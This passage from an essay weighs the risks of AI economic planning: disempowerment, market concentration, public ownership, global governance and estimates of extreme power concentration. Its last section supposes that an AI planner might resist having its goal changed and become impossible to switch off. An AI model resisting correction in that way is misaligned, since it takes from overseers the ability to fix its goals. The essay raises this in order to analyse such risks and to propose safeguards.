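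*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that such scenarios show society heading for disaster without serious opposition. People who expect to lose their influence may organise, strike or vote for restrictions long before they lose it. Opposition to data centres is an early example. The Korea Times' *The AI curse* (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centres in their area, and argues that people still have leverage because these centres need land, water and electricity. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that people would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

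These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but they are strongest while governments still need people to enforce the law. For example, a local council can block a data centre today because the police and courts will uphold its decision.

### Competition, law and public ownership

If many companies offer equally good AI, none can dictate terms, because customers can switch. But that competition may not last. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash could let the largest firms absorb their rivals, as happened with railways. Competition also does little to prevent gradual disempowerment, and could speed it up, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that doesn't.

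Governments can use the law to preserve competition. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention blocking mergers, breaking up companies, and requiring firms to let customers take their data elsewhere. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) similarly proposes AI systems run by local organisations that people can leave. The right to leave is most useful when people have a better alternative, so these laws have to come before one firm dominates. Laws that require a human doctor or judge to make certain decisions would also slow centralisation, but would reduce efficiency somewhat.

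Public ownership would give citizens a claim on the profits. *Participatory AI* (2025) wants governments to run AI like a public utility, and workers to own the AI tools they use. But a state that owned the most powerful AI would be hard to control. Torges (2026) estimates in *Paths to extreme power concentration* that if superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys whoever controls it, there is about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes involving only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points, mainly because governments can stop companies. These are largely gut estimates, but the reasoning behind them gives grounds to doubt that public control is safe.

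Supporters of democratic planning want to spread power more widely. In the 1990s, Michael Albert and Robin Hahnel proposed that councils of workers and consumers submit plans for what to make and use, then revise them over several rounds until the plans fit together. Critics have long complained that this would take too many meetings. AI agents could attend most of them and ask their owners only about important choices. People would still disagree about the overall goals, and whoever supplied the agents could influence the result.

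AI could also help people whom markets serve badly. Drug companies have little reason to study diseases that mostly affect the poor, and a planner that gave poor people more weight would direct more research to those diseases. But a government can do much of this without planning the economy, by paying for the research or giving poor people money. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) suggests that AI could also make expertise cheap, which could help ordinary people deal with experts and firms and check what politicians tell them.

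### No one governs the world economy

No organisation has the authority to plan the global economy. The United Nations can't tax anyone or tell a factory what to make. The International Monetary Fund can set conditions only for countries that want its loans. The World Trade Organization rules on disputes, but its appeals body stopped working in 2019 after the United States blocked new judges.

Governments are also competing over the technology such a planner would need. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in 2022, and China directs money to its own AI industry. Oversight can be weak even within one country. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026. The commitment left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the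 power to punish them. Görgen adds that governments in poorer countries could only watch.

A treaty for a global planner would first have to settle how much weight to give each country's people. World output is about $25,600 per person after adjusting for price differences between countries, and American output per person is more than three times that. If the planner counted everyone equally and valued an extra dollar more when it went to someone poor, it would move huge amounts from rich countries to poor ones. Rich countries wouldn't sign such a treaty, and poor countries would have little reason to accept one that weighted people by wealth. Nobody can force a powerful state to take part in the way that a state can force its citizens.

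Governments would also worry about who could use the system against them. *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026) summarises work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on how states use central networks to coerce others. Their examples include SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks and cut off many Iranian banks in 2012. A system that allocated the world's steel, grain and chips would give whoever controlled it far more power to coerce others.

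Countries have reached narrower agreements, such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They might similarly agree to let an algorithm share out vaccines in a pandemic. Without a treaty, planning the whole global economy would require one country or group to dominate the rest. Torges considers an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI one of the two most likely routes to extreme concentration of power.

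### When nobody can change the goal

Suppose a planner with real power used the AI Economist's first goal, equality times productivity. This score is based on coins, not effort, so it would rise if everyone worked seven days a week. Workers in the simulation could respond to bad policies by working less, but real workers couldn't if the planner assigned jobs and punished absence. Goodhart's law applies here too, and a more capable planner would pursue the score more thoroughly.

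A mistake like this needn't be a disaster if people can correct it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals and rules. Delegation threatens humanity's future when people permanently lose that ability.

People could lose control of an AI planner even without a rebellion by the AI. After it had run every supply chain for 20 years, perhaps no firm or ministry would know how to replace it, and switching it off could stop food deliveries. Officials who benefited from its mistakes might defend it. The planner might also resist having its goal changed, because the change would usually make it worse at achieving the current one. Developers can train AI systems to accept correction, but current methods are imperfect.

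A country could lower the risk by testing the planner in one region, keeping independent firms in every important industry, and making its authority expire unless voters renew it. Each precaution would reduce the efficiency that planning was supposed to provide.

Someone also has to hold the power to correct the planner, and whoever can rewrite its goal controls the economy. It would be safer to let any one of several independent bodies pause the planner, as the exchange paused trading during the flash crash, but require a much wider vote to change its goal. This works only while the planner and whoever commands the police and the army obey the rules.
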